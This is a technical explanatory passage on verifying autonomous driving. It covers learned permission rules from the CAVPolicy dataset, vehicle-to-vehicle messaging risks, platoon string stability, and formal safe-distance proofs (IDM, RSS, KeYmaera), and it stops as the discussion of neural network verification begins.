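Either T > V or T > 2 fits the first two rows. The third row rules out T > 2, which would forbid an acceptable approval. T > V alone doesn't exclude the fourth row, so the learner must add T > R, and only this pair fits all four rows. If several selections fit, ILASP returns one of the shortest.

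The learner needs so few examples because somebody has already supplied the idea of comparing levels. If the hypothesis space contained only fixed thresholds such as T > 2, the learner would not find the right rule with any number of examples.

### The CAVPolicy data

The team published its data as DAIS-ITA's *CAVPolicy*. Each row describes a request to carry out a driving task. In the published sample row, the task is adaptive speed control. A human and the system share control, and the human monitors the road and takes over if something fails. Weather, visibility and congestion all have a severity of 0 on a scale from 0 to 10. The task requires level 1, the vehicle has level 3 and the region permits level 4, so the result is "approved".

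The dataset covers every combination of 6 vehicles, 6 regions, 5 tasks and 11 severities for each of the three conditions:

6 × 6 × 5 × 11³ = 180 × 1,331 = 239,580.

(The repository writes 1,331 as "3^11", which would be 177,147, but its total is correct.)

The researchers wrote a rule and a program applied it to every row, so no driver, engineer or regulator judged the requests individually. The rule combines the three severities into a weighted score. If the score is 95 or above, every task needs level 5. For scores from 75 to below 95, a task needs level 5 instead of 4 if the system handles control, monitoring and fallback. The rule approves a request only if the task's required level exceeds neither the vehicle's level nor the region's.

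The number of combinations the rule approves depends heavily on the score. Below 75, the five tasks need levels 0 to 4. A task at level t is within both limits for (6 − t)² of the 36 vehicle-region pairs, so the rule approves 36 + 25 + 16 + 9 + 4 = 90 of the 180 combinations. From 75 to just under 95, it approves 87. At 95 and above, it approves only 5, one for each task, all with the level 5 vehicle in the level 5 region.

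One of the five tasks is at level 0, where a human does all the driving. In the worst conditions the rule refuses even this task unless the vehicle has level 5, so a person may not drive a level 4 car by hand through a storm. DAIS-ITA justifies the threshold by pointing out that vehicles below level 5 may be unable to drive themselves in extreme conditions, but that is hardly a reason to refuse a human driver. Anyone who reads the rule can find this fault in a few minutes, whereas finding it in a neural network trained on the same 239,580 rows would require somebody to think of testing for it.

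### How well the rules were learned

Bertino and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, report that the model reached higher accuracy than shallow machine learning (methods without deep networks) from fewer examples when the policies were complex. This is plausible because the target is a comparison between columns. A logical rule can express "T does not exceed V" in one line, while a decision tree that splits on one column at a time, for example, needs separate branches for each level.

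But the result is weak evidence about real permissions. The experiment shows that the learner can recover a short logical rule, which is what this kind of learner is built to find, from a small sample whose labels contain no mistakes or disagreements. It doesn't show that the rule is a good one, or that the learner would cope with decisions by people who contradict each other. The labelling method was a deliberate choice. Cunnington, White and de Mel (2019), in *Synthetic Ground Truth Generation for Evaluating Generative Policy Models*, generated military data in much the same way, with approvals that follow from logic the user writes, because little public data existed.

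Bertino and colleagues also tried the approach on access control for computer systems, using a public set of requests and responses, with more mixed results. The learner got some policies right, but in one case it based a policy on the ages of the subject and the resource, which happened to fit the examples, and in another it treated the response "not applicable" as a decision. The researchers also warn against generalising too far. If a few database administrators in the examples have a certain permission, a rule that grants it to all administrators is short and fits the data, but it may be a security hole. A vehicle that learned from a few approvals in one region could likewise wrongly extend them to the next region.

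The examples also have to be text or tables. Cunnington, Russo and colleagues (2019) tested a way round this in *Towards a Coalition Focused Neural-Symbolic Generative Policy Model*. They used London traffic camera images, with red buses standing in for enemy vehicles, to decide whether a supply convoy should proceed, change its route or call for ground troops. People wrote the decision rules, and neural networks learned to supply the facts. This combination was more accurate than a network that went straight from images to decisions, but still far too inaccurate for real use. Accuracy came close to 100% when the researchers replaced the camera images with pictures of handwritten digits, so the problem was recognising buses, not the rules.

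Later work has eased some of the other limits. CAVPolicy lists the required level in a separate column, but a vehicle on the road might see only which requests succeeded and have to infer the levels. *Scalable Non-observational Predicate Learning in ASP*, by Law, Russo and colleagues, presents a learner for problems of this type. In the paper's example, it infers people's clearance levels and files' security levels from a record of who may open which files. On a task with annotated surveillance video, it took about 298 seconds on a desktop computer, compared with 489 for ILASP. At that speed, a vehicle could learn in the background, but not while waiting to make a decision.

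*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning* (Wei and AbdAlmageed, 2026) uses the same logic language closer to vehicle control, as part of planning a trajectory. A large language model extracts rules from the scene, and a solver arbitrates between them. The solver's deductions are traceable, but if the language model extracts a wrong rule, those deductions will be valid but based on a false premise.

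### What a solver can check

Because a learned permission model consists of rules, a solver can answer questions about all situations at once. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the model ever approves a task above the vehicle's level. The engineer lets the levels and conditions take any permitted value, requires the decision to be "approve" and T > V, and asks the solver for an answer set. If none exists, the engineer has formally verified that the model never approves such a task in the stated range. If one exists, it describes a specific situation in which the model wrongly approves a task.

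Bertino and colleagues list four qualities to check in a set of policies:

- Consistency means that no two policies contradict each other.
- Completeness means that at least one policy covers every action that needs a decision.
- Relevance means that every policy applies to something that can occur.
- Minimality means that no policy is redundant.

Without the third constraint, the small grammar above would have a consistency fault, because its language would contain both "approve" and "reject" for the same request. Law and colleagues studied how hard it is to answer such questions about answer set grammars in general, in particular whether a given string belongs to the language and whether the language contains any strings. If the language is empty, the vehicle has no answer for the situation. Restricting which features of the logic language the conditions can use makes these questions easier.

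The same checks also work on policies that others have learned. In Bertino and colleagues' architecture, a vehicle can receive such policies, and a checking component tests them for conflicts with local conditions before the vehicle uses them.

The solver assumes, without checking, that the weather score is 40 and that the vehicle performs at level 4. The model also only determines which types of task are permitted. Behind the cyclist, it could permit overtaking on this road in this weather, but something else has to judge the gap to the oncoming car and choose the path.

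### Planning with other vehicles' observations

*An Agent-based Modelling Framework for Driving Policy Learning* (2017) is an early proposal for roadside units to supply driving policies to connected vehicles. Each unit records successful manoeuvres at its site, trains a policy on them by imitation and transmits it to approaching vehicles. A vehicle at an unfamiliar junction would therefore have a policy learned from earlier drivers there. However, it would have received that policy only moments before using it, and the policy would have been trained only on manoeuvres that went well. Such recordings contain few recoveries from mistakes, so the policy would be open to the compounding errors that DAgger was designed to correct.

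The alternative is to leave the policy in the vehicle and share observations. An uncompressed colour image of 448 by 280 pixels takes about 376 kilobytes. A list of 32 road users with ten numbers each takes about 1.3 kilobytes, but it discards details such as the cyclist's glance over their shoulder. As a compromise, the sender can run the first layers of its neural network and transmit the output, called features, which can keep such details in less space than the image. But features have no units or fixed meaning, so the receiving network has to learn to interpret them, usually by training together with the sending network.

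An object list is the easiest kind of shared information to add to an existing planner. Diffusion Planner already works from such a list, and a car reported by radio could be one more entry. But its input ends at a radius of 100 metres, and the rule for passing the cyclist requires a gap of 150 metres, so the planner would discard the distant car that the message was sent to report. Engineers would have to widen the radius and retrain the network on scenes with distant traffic.

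Suppose the cyclist is on a bend 300 metres long where the ego vehicle can see only 90 metres ahead. The vehicle can never confirm a gap of 150 metres with its own sensors, so it follows at 5 metres per second and takes 60 seconds to get through. If a roadside camera covers the whole bend and reports it empty, the vehicle can pass and save up to 40 seconds.

A report that the road is clear has to come from something that can see the empty road. Silence isn't enough, because an oncoming car may have no radio or its message may have been lost. A learned planner can easily mistake silence for a clear road. If every car in its training data transmits reliably, the two always occur together, so the planner doesn't learn to distinguish them. This is the same kind of shortcut as learning to brake when the dashboard light comes on. Engineers can weaken the link by deleting and delaying messages at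 random during training, but they need to test the remedy each time, since hiding inputs at random only partly solved a similar problem in Diffusion Planner.

The grammar in the earlier example has the same weakness in readable form. Its condition "not severe_weather" holds whenever no report of severe weather has arrived, so if the weather service fails in a storm, the model will approve adaptive speed control. One extra line repairs it:

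`:- decision(approve)@1, not recent_weather_report.`

### Late, lost and false messages

*Generative Models and Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists several weaknesses of AI systems that cooperate across vehicles, including signal loss, latency, network failures, data security and the lack of common standards between manufacturers. Each of these adds to the situations that a proof or test has to cover.

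Take the age of a message first. The overtaking rule's 150 metres allow for 5 seconds at a closing speed of 30 metres per second. If the message about the oncoming car is τ seconds old, the gap has shrunk by 30τ metres since then. The oncoming driver may also have accelerated. Allowing for an acceleration of up to 3 metres per second squared while the message was on its way, and constant speed after that, the reported gap must be at least

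30τ + 1.5τ² + 5(30 + 3τ).

The required gap is 173 metres for a message half a second old and 246 metres for one 2 seconds old. The formula needs an accurate τ, so the two vehicles' clocks must agree. A clock error of a tenth of a second shifts the required gap by about 5 metres.

Engineers can put this formula into a rule-based planner. They can also give a learned planner the message age as an input, but then nobody can read off how much extra distance the planner allows. They can still test one necessary property, that the planner never becomes more likely to pass as its information gets older, by keeping a scene fixed and raising the age step by step. The PlanT 2.0 experiment with the rotated car was a test of this type.

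Message loss is harder to bound. Suppose a car transmits ten times a second and each message has a 10% chance of being lost. If losses are independent, the probability of losing five in a row is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so this happens about once every three hours. Real losses are often not independent. A hill or lorry that blocks the view can also weaken the radio signal, so messages are most likely to be lost where the vehicle needs them most, and a test that deletes messages at random will not reproduce this pattern.

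Digital signatures can show who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not that it is true. A car with a faulty position sensor will put a valid signature on a wrong position, and so will one that an attacker controls. The ego vehicle can check messages against its own sensors, but only for the part of the road it can see, where it needs the messages least.

One way to limit the damage from false messages is to let the vehicle use messages to rule out a manoeuvre but never to authorise one. If the ego vehicle passes only when its own sensors confirm the gap, a false "road clear" message cannot send it into the opposite lane. However, this design also gives up the 40 seconds on the bend. A false warning can still do harm if the vehicle brakes hard for a nonexistent car while another vehicle is following closely, so the response to warnings needs its own check.

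Mixed software versions multiply the cases to verify. Five versions produce 15 different pairings of two vehicles, counting pairs with the same version, and a line of six vehicles can have 5⁶ = 15,625 arrangements of versions. If vehicles share object lists, a field such as "speed in metres per second" can have the same meaning in every version. If they share learned features, retraining the sender can change the meaning of every number it transmits, and a receiver that worked the day before may misread them without any error message.

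### A platoon, and a property that can be proved

A platoon is a line of vehicles that follow one another closely, often with each vehicle receiving the speed of the one ahead by radio. If the leader slows a little, the next vehicle reacts, then the one after it. A platoon is string stable if such a disturbance does not grow as it travels back along the line. In an unstable platoon, light braking by the leader can force vehicles at the back to make an emergency stop.

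For a simple controller, string stability has a short proof. Let every vehicle aim for a gap that it would cover in h seconds at its current speed. If it holds that gap exactly, the difference in speed to the vehicle ahead determines its acceleration. With a delay of τ seconds for the message and the response of the car, vehicle i follows

h dvᵢ(t)/dt = vᵢ₋₁(t − τ) − vᵢ(t − τ).

Now suppose the speed of the vehicle ahead swings around its average with angular frequency ω. The follower's speed swings at the same frequency, and the ratio of the two amplitudes is

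|G(ω)| = 1 / √(1 − 2hω sin(ωτ) + h²ω²).

The ratio is at most 1 when hω ≥ 2 sin(ωτ). Since sin(ωτ) is never greater than ωτ, this is true at every frequency if h ≥ 2τ. If h is smaller than 2τ, the condition fails for slow oscillations. The platoon is therefore string stable exactly when the time gap is at least twice the delay.

Suppose the time gap is 1 second and the leader's speed varies by 0.5 metres per second, in an oscillation that repeats about every 6.3 seconds (ω = 1). With a delay of 0.3 seconds, each vehicle passes on 84% of the oscillation, so the tenth follower's speed varies by only 0.09 metres per second. With a delay of 0.7 seconds, each vehicle passes on 119%, and the tenth follower's speed varies by 2.7 metres per second.

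The result also implies that vehicles need a longer time gap when communication gets worse. With a delay of 0.7 seconds, the gap must be at least 1.4 seconds, which at 25 metres per second means 35 metres instead of 25. The proof assumes a constant delay, while real messages arrive irregularly. Engineers can deal with this by holding every message until it reaches a fixed age, which lengthens the delay, and by widening the gap when a message misses the deadline.

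It also solves the problem of mixed versions for controllers of this kind. The amplitude at the back of the line is the amplitude at the front multiplied by each vehicle's ratio. If no ratio exceeds 1, neither does the product, whatever the order of the vehicles. Five versions therefore need only five proofs, rather than one for each of the 15,625 possible arrangements.

All of this assumes a linear system, in which doubling a disturbance doubles the response, and the response to two disturbances together is the sum of the separate responses. Any disturbance is a sum of oscillations, so in a linear system it is enough to check each frequency once. Even with a linear controller, a vehicle stops responding linearly when its brakes reach their limit, so string stability alone does not rule out a collision in an emergency stop.

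A learned controller is generally nonlinear. It might ignore changes in speed below 0.3 metres per second and brake sharply above that. The platoon would then appear stable in a test with a small oscillation, but a slightly larger oscillation could set off a chain of hard braking. The ratio |G(ω)| no longer describes the vehicle, because the response depends on the size of the disturbance and on what else is happening. If the controller samples its actions, two identical disturbances can produce different responses. Engineers can approximate the network by a linear formula near a steady speed, but the resulting proof covers only disturbances small enough for the approximation to hold.

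A broader condition would still allow separate proofs for each version. It requires that the squared deviation in a vehicle's speed, added up over time, never exceeds that of the vehicle ahead. If every vehicle satisfies it, the disturbance cannot grow along the line, whether the controllers are linear or not. For the simple controller, the inequality h ≥ 2τ determines whether the condition holds. For a neural network, a proof would have to cover every speed history the vehicle ahead could produce.

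## What can be proved about rule-based controllers

When a controller consists of a few formulas, one proof can cover every way the vehicle ahead might speed up or slow down. The clearest examples concern following another car without hitting it.

### A controller with six parameters

The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which beat every learned planner in Dauner and colleagues' closed-loop comparison, is a controller of this kind. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, developed it to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. Its acceleration formula, a[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²], compares the actual gap s with a desired gap s* that depends on the car's speed v:

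s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)).

Δv is the speed at which the car is closing in on the one ahead. The rest are fixed parameters, most with an everyday meaning. Treiber and colleagues used a target speed v₀ of 120 km/h, a time gap T of 1.6 seconds, a minimum gap s₀ of 2 metres, and a maximum acceleration a and comfortable braking rate b of 0.73 and 1.67 metres per second squared. The exponent δ, set to 4, determines how the acceleration decreases near the target speed.

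An engineer can calculate from these numbers what the car will do. Behind another car travelling at a steady 20 metres per second, it settles at a gap of about 36 metres. If it approaches a stationary obstacle at that speed, stopping within 100 metres requires constant braking at 2 metres per second squared, and at that distance the formula gives 2.7. Stopping within 150 metres requires 1.3, but the formula gives only 0.9 at first, so the car must brake harder later.

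Treiber and colleagues described the model as collision-free. In *Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)*, Albeaik, Bayen and colleagues (2021) proved that the gap never closes as long as the equations have a solution. With the parameters above, their theorem guarantees that the gap stays above 0.58 metres if two cars start at the same speed with a normal gap and the one in front never brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared.

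This guarantee holds only if the car can brake harder than any real car can. If a car at 20 metres per second finds a stationary vehicle 10 metres ahead, the formula gives a deceleration of about 340 metres per second squared, roughly 35 times the acceleration of gravity. A proof about a real car has to take its braking limit into account.

### The distance that is always enough

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, started from those limits. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), has five common-sense rules. For the first, not hitting anyone from behind, they calculated how large a gap a car must leave to avoid a collision in the worst case.

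Suppose the front car brakes at its maximum rate B until it stops. The rear car accelerates at its maximum rate A for the ρ seconds it takes to react, then brakes at a rate of only b. Let v be the speed of the rear car and w the speed of the front car.

- While reacting, the rear car covers vρ + ½Aρ² and reaches the speed v + Aρ.
- While braking, it covers another (v + Aρ)²/(2b).
- The front car covers w²/(2B) before it stops.

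The rear car must stop before it reaches the place where the front car stopped, so the gap at the start must be at least

d = vρ + ½Aρ² + (v + Aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second. The rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, while the front car brakes at 8. The rear car covers 10.25 metres while reacting and 55.1 metres while braking from 21 metres per second. The front car covers 25 metres while braking, so the safe distance is 40.4 metres. If the rear car also brakes at 8, the safe distance falls to 12.8 metres.

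The result therefore depends heavily on what engineers assume about brakes. The rear car's controller cannot determine how hard the front car can brake. Assuming a very high braking rate makes the proof apply to more real situations but also makes the car drive more defensively. In the extreme case, the controller treats every vehicle ahead as stationary, which in this example requires a gap of 65.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic could not flow normally at such distances, and they want regulators to set the values.

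The calculation compares only the positions where the cars stop, so the proof must also rule out an earlier collision. If the rear car brakes less strongly than the front car, then once their speeds are equal, the front car is slower until both stop. The gap is therefore smallest at either the start or the end. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, calls this condition on braking crucial. Suppose instead that a car that brakes at 8 follows a lorry that brakes at no more than 4, with the other numbers unchanged. The formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the car gets 1.9 metres closer to the lorry before its speed drops below the lorry's.

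### From one emergency to a whole drive

To cover a whole drive, RSS adds a rule for the rear car. While the gap is larger than d, the car may do anything within its acceleration limit. Once the gap becomes too small, the car must, within ρ seconds, start braking at b or harder and continue until the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it must wait.

The proof that this prevents collisions is by induction, moving from one safe moment to the next. Suppose there has been no collision so far and the gap is safe. If the gap stays safe, there is no collision, because it would have to become unsafe before it could reach zero. Otherwise, there is a first moment when the gap shrinks to d. From then on, the rear car responds as the rule requires, and the calculation of d shows that it can brake to a standstill without touching the front car. Either the gap becomes safe again while the car is braking,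 or the car stops and waits until it does. The same argument then applies from that safe moment, and so on for the rest of the drive.

When several vehicles are nearby, the car calculates the acceleration limit that each one imposes and obeys the strictest. This works because only the rear car of each pair has to react. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain that if a car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, it would have to accelerate and brake at once if the car in front braked at the same time.

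### Letting a computer check the proof

Six years before RSS, Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011), in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, had proved the safety of a similar controller. They used KeYmaera, a program that checks proofs about systems combining physical motion with separate control decisions. In their model, a car may always brake, at any rate between b and B, and a stationary car may stay where it is. It may choose any other acceleration up to A only if

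x + v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(½Aε² + εv) < y + w²/(2B),

where x and y are the positions of the rear and front cars and ε is the longest time before the car can react again. Multiplying out the square in the RSS formula gives exactly the same terms, so this condition also requires 40.4 metres in the example.

The proof uses an invariant, a statement that remains true throughout the drive:

x + v²/(2b) < y + w²/(2B).

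The left side is the point where the rear car would stop if it braked at b, and the right side is the point where the front car would stop if it braked at B. The front car's stopping point never moves backwards, because that car never brakes harder than B. It remains to check the rear car's three options:

- If the rear car brakes at b or harder, its stopping point does not move forward.
- If it accelerates, its stopping point moves forward at no more than (1 + A/b) times its speed. In ε seconds the car covers at most ½Aε² + εv, so the stopping point moves by no more than the margin in the control condition.
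- If it stands still, its stopping point stays where it is.

The invariant also rules out a collision. At the moment of collision, both cars would be in the same place and the rear car would be at least as fast. Since b is no greater than B, the rear car's stopping point would be level with or ahead of the front car's, which contradicts the invariant.

Loos and colleagues checked the two-car case in KeYmaera and used it to prove theorems for any number of cars in a lane and any number of lanes. In the model, a car that changes lanes disappears from one lane and appears in another, but only at a safe distance from the cars ahead and behind. If engineers replace the cruise controller, they need to repeat only the two-car proof.

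The theorems assume that every car follows the control rules, knows which car is directly ahead and receives accurate data about it within ε seconds. They also assume straight lanes and accelerations that take effect instantly. Loos and colleagues left sensor errors and curved lanes to future work.

For connected cars, ε includes the wait for a radio message. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 second increases the safe distance in the example from 40.4 to 56.5 metres. A longer time limit makes it more likely that an update arrives, but it lowers the acceleration that is safe in the meantime. Loos, Witmer and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Efficiency analysis of formally verified adaptive cruise controllers* (2013).

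Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used a later version of the program, KeYmaera X, to check the RSS distance. They proved that it prevents collisions and that any smaller distance would allow one. They did the same for cars driving towards each other in one lane, but did not prove the case of sideways movement. The proof does not carry over directly because a car can drift left and then right without stopping, but has to stop before it can reverse.

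### Writing traffic rules in logic

Keeping a safe distance is also a legal duty, and laws are written in ordinary language. German law generally requires a gap that lets the driver stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), which checks driving decisions proposed by a language model, formalizes this rule by requiring the gap to any vehicle ahead to exceed a calculated distance. The formula resembles the RSS one but leaves out acceleration during the reaction time, so it gives 35 metres for the two cars in the example instead of 40.4. Both are reasonable readings of the law, and a proof about one doesn't establish the other.

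*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) observes that formal traffic rules mostly use the operator "always". Rules about durations need a logic that can also measure time. Researchers have mostly translated the rules into logic by hand, but *TR2MTL* (2024) uses large language models.

Karimi and Duggirala (2020), in *Formalizing traffic rules for uncontrolled intersections*, translated right-of-way rules from California's driver handbook. One of them applies at intersections without stop or yield signs, where a driver must yield to traffic that is already in the intersection. For two vehicles V1 and V2, it becomes:

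`mustYieldToForRule(V1, V2, yieldToInside) ↔ atTheIntersection(V1) ∧ inTheIntersection(V2)`

↔ means "exactly when" and ∧ means "and". The label `yieldToInside` records which rule created the duty, because different rules can require different actions. Karimi and Duggirala wrote the rules in the logic language that answer set grammars also use, and a solver applied them to cars in the CARLA simulator. CARLA's standard controller let cars through such intersections one at a time. The formal rules made traffic more realistic and let more cars through.

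The word "yield" was the difficult part because its meaning depends on the situation. At a yield sign, it means slowing down and stopping if necessary. In the passing lane, it means moving to the right for a faster vehicle. On a steep road too narrow for two cars, it means the driver facing downhill must back up. The handbook doesn't define the word for intersections without signs, so Karimi and Duggirala chose "slow down or stop", depending on the context. Sisask and colleagues had a similar difficulty when looking for an algorithm to decide whether a car had yielded.

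Rules can also contradict each other. At an intersection without signs, a driver must yield to a vehicle on the right that arrives at the same time. At a T-junction, however, traffic on the through road goes first, even when the other vehicle comes from the right. Karimi and Duggirala let the more specific rule override the general one. *Towards a Digital Highway Code* (2022) proposes combining formal rules in one model to find such conflicts automatically. Engineers can then rank the rules. In Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety*, for example, avoiding a crash takes priority over staying in the lane, provided that swerving doesn't cause another crash.

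No list of exceptions to traffic rules can be complete. *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sartor and Wyner, 2025), which translates parts of the UK Highway Code, gives the example of a driver who passes a red light to make way for an emergency vehicle. The framework therefore includes a general term for abnormal situations. The vehicle can invoke this term with its own justification, and a separate component judges afterwards whether the justification was good enough. This makes the rules more realistic but weakens what can be proved, from "the car never passes a red light" to "the car never passes a red light without a justification".

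### Where the proofs stop

A proof applies to a mathematical model of the car, and the real car may differ from the model. Suppose the engineers assumed that the rear car brakes at 4 metres per second squared, but with worn tyres it manages only 3. If it follows at 40.4 metres, the distance proved safe under that assumption, and the worst case occurs, it hits the front car at 10.5 metres per second (38 km/h).

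The formulas also depend on correct measurements. Engineers can allow for limited errors by increasing the required gap. If the measured gap may be wrong by 2 metres and each measured speed by 0.5 metres per second, the required gap in the example rises from 40.4 to 46.5 metres. No increase in the required gap can compensate for a perception network that fails to detect the vehicle.

Other drivers must also behave within limits. For cars driving towards each other in the same lane, the RSS distance assumes that both will brake. If the ego vehicle and the oncoming car in the cyclist scene each travel at 15 metres per second, the distance is 79.5 metres, using the same reaction time, acceleration and braking rate of 4 metres per second squared as before. If the oncoming driver keeps going at the same speed, the cars can collide after about 3 seconds, even though the ego vehicle responds correctly.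 On a motorway, a driver in the next lane can swerve into the ego vehicle and leave it no way to avoid a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aim to prove that the car never causes an accident, which is weaker than proving that it is never in one.

The largest gap is the situations that the rules omit. Each RSS rule covers one type of situation, such as following in a single lane, and needs its own proof. Hasuo notes that the number of situations is huge and that a complete set of rules would take enormous effort. Proving that a complete driving system follows the rules is also hard, because real systems contain numerical optimisation and learned components.

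### Whether rules are too brittle

Those who favour learned policies see these omissions as the main weakness of rules. The overtaking rule for the cyclist scene checks the gap to the oncoming car, but not whether the cyclist is about to turn left across the ego vehicle's path. A policy trained on human driving may have learned to wait when a cyclist glances over their shoulder, even though nobody wrote that rule. The rule-based planner PDM-Closed did much worse on nuPlan's hard test set than on its ordinary one, which gives this view some support. Sartor and Wyner, who work on formal rules, also warn that a strict legal framework may make vehicles less adaptable and that following the law to the letter can be dangerous.

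Defenders of rule-based controllers reply that engineers can trace a failure to its cause and repair it. Strauss and Mitsch demonstrated this tracing on a faulty controller that caused a rear-end collision in simulation. A monitor derived from their proof identified the condition the controller had violated by accelerating for one more time step when it should already have been braking. Braking when the monitor raised the alarm would have prevented the collision.

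The IDM is an example of a controller that needed repair. Albeaik and colleagues found that its formula fails when a car starts closer to the vehicle ahead than the minimum gap s₀, which can happen in simulations after a lane change or at a motorway entrance. For a stationary car, the acceleration is at most a[1 − (s₀/s)²], which is negative if s is less than s₀, so the car starts to reverse. In one of their simulations, with a gap of 1 metre, the calculated velocity fell towards minus infinity in about 1.1 seconds. This happens because the term (v/v₀)^δ, which should slow a car that is driving too fast, keeps the same sign when the car reverses and makes it go backwards even faster.

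The simplest repair is to replace negative speeds with zero when calculating the car's movement. Albeaik and colleagues showed that this makes the car wait too long after the vehicle ahead has left, because while the car stands still, the underlying speed value keeps falling below zero and then takes time to recover. They then changed the acceleration formula itself and proved that the new versions do not break down.

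Mathematical analysis revealed both faults before anyone had to observe them on a road. Engineers cannot examine a learned policy in this way, and PlanT 2.0 needed an experiment to discover its planner's faulty rule. But analysis can find faults only in the rules that exist. Analysing the overtaking formula would not reveal that the cyclist might turn left, because the formula has no variable for the cyclist's intentions.

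## Why proofs are hard for neural driving policies

A trained neural network is a very long formula. Its weights are fixed numbers, and a computer can follow every multiplication and addition from input to output, so a proof about a neural driving policy is possible in principle. In practice, the existing proofs cover small networks in narrow situations. There are four obstacles. First, exact answers can take exponentially longer to compute as networks grow. Second, nobody has a formula for the set of images a camera might record. Third, errors in the analysis build up as the car drives. Fourth, a generative planner's output depends on random numbers as well as on the scene.

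### Bounding the output of a small network

Many networks alternate between weighted sums and the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. To verify such a network, an engineer specifies a set of inputs and asks which outputs they can produce. Bound propagation works through the network layer by layer to compute a range that contains every possible output.

Take a network with two ReLUs,

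y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

and let x be anywhere between −1 and 1. The simplest form of bound propagation, interval arithmetic, tracks only the smallest and largest possible value at each stage. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. But y is just the absolute value of x, and its true range is 0 to 1. The two ReLUs can never both be 1, since one is zero whenever the other is positive, and interval arithmetic discards this connection. Its answer is still valid, because it includes every possible output. If the specification were y ≤ 1.5, however, the network would satisfy it and interval arithmetic could not prove it.

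Splitting the input at 0 recovers the true range. For x between −1 and 0, the first ReLU is always 0 and the second lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 1. The other half gives the same range. Verifiers automate this with a method called branch and bound. They split the problem, compute bounds for each part, and keep splitting the parts that remain undecided.

CROWN, the method behind most current tools, can often keep the connection without splitting. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

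αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When CROWN adds these upper lines, x cancels and leaves y ≤ 1. If both lower lines have the same α, they cancel too and leave y ≥ 0, so CROWN finds the exact range. With α = 1 for the first ReLU and α = 0 for the second, the lower bound would be y ≥ x, which allows values down to −1. Later versions of CROWN therefore adjust the slopes to make the bounds as tight as possible.

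The direction of the calculation also affects how tight the bounds are. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) explains that CROWN works backwards from the output, so it can take later layers into account when it bounds earlier ones. Methods that work forwards enclose each layer separately and accumulate more slack. CROWN's lines also leave some slack. In the example, the upper bound at x = 0 is 1, while the true output is 0. In a deep network, every later layer builds on such overestimates.

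### Why exact answers can take exponential time

Branch and bound can always reach an exact answer for a ReLU network, because only linear formulas remain once the verifier has fixed each ReLU as on or off. But n undecided ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations, which is about 10¹⁵ for 50 ReLUs.

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network can produce a forbidden output is NP-complete. A proposed bad input is easy to check, but there is probably no fast method for finding one that works for every network, because such a method would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) later closed a gap in the proof.

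*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) notes that the hardness proof starts from 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle. Each clause in the puzzle is a condition such as "a is true, or b is true, or c is false", and the question is whether some assignment satisfies all the clauses. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, a network can compute this clause as

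1 − ReLU(c − a − b),

which is 0 if a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, and 1 for every other assignment. A network's inputs could also be fractions, so it needs a second expression, x − ReLU(2x − 1), which for x between 0 and 1 is zero only at the two ends. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input makes every clause equal 1 and every one of these second expressions equal 0. A verifier that could quickly decide whether any network reaches a given output could therefore quickly solve any such puzzle.

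Restricting a network's shape does not make verification easy. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is already hard for networks with two layers, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) reports the same for deep networks only four neurons wide. But these results concern the worst case. When the set of inputs is small, most ReLUs stay on or stay off for every input in the set, so a verifier has to consider the on and off cases separately only for the rest.

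Researchers compare their verification tools in a yearly competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN came first among 13 tools. It optimises the slopes of CROWN's lines, splits undecided ReLUs and computes bounds for many parts at once on a graphics processor. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. Even so, the organisers call verifying neural networks "an open problem".

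Rounding also makes proofs harder. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds after every operation. Earlier competitions between verification tools allowed a small tolerance when checking an input claimed to violate a property, so one tool could prove the property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, the organisers stopped letting borderline cases overrule a proof. They acknowledge that the result of such a case can still depend on the software that runs the network, and a car's computer may round differently from the one used for the proof.

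Most language models and many driving planners are transformers, which add another difficulty. Their attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input, so the formulas stay nonlinear even after each ReLU is fixed as active or inactive. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists transformers among the open problems.

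### No formula for realistic images

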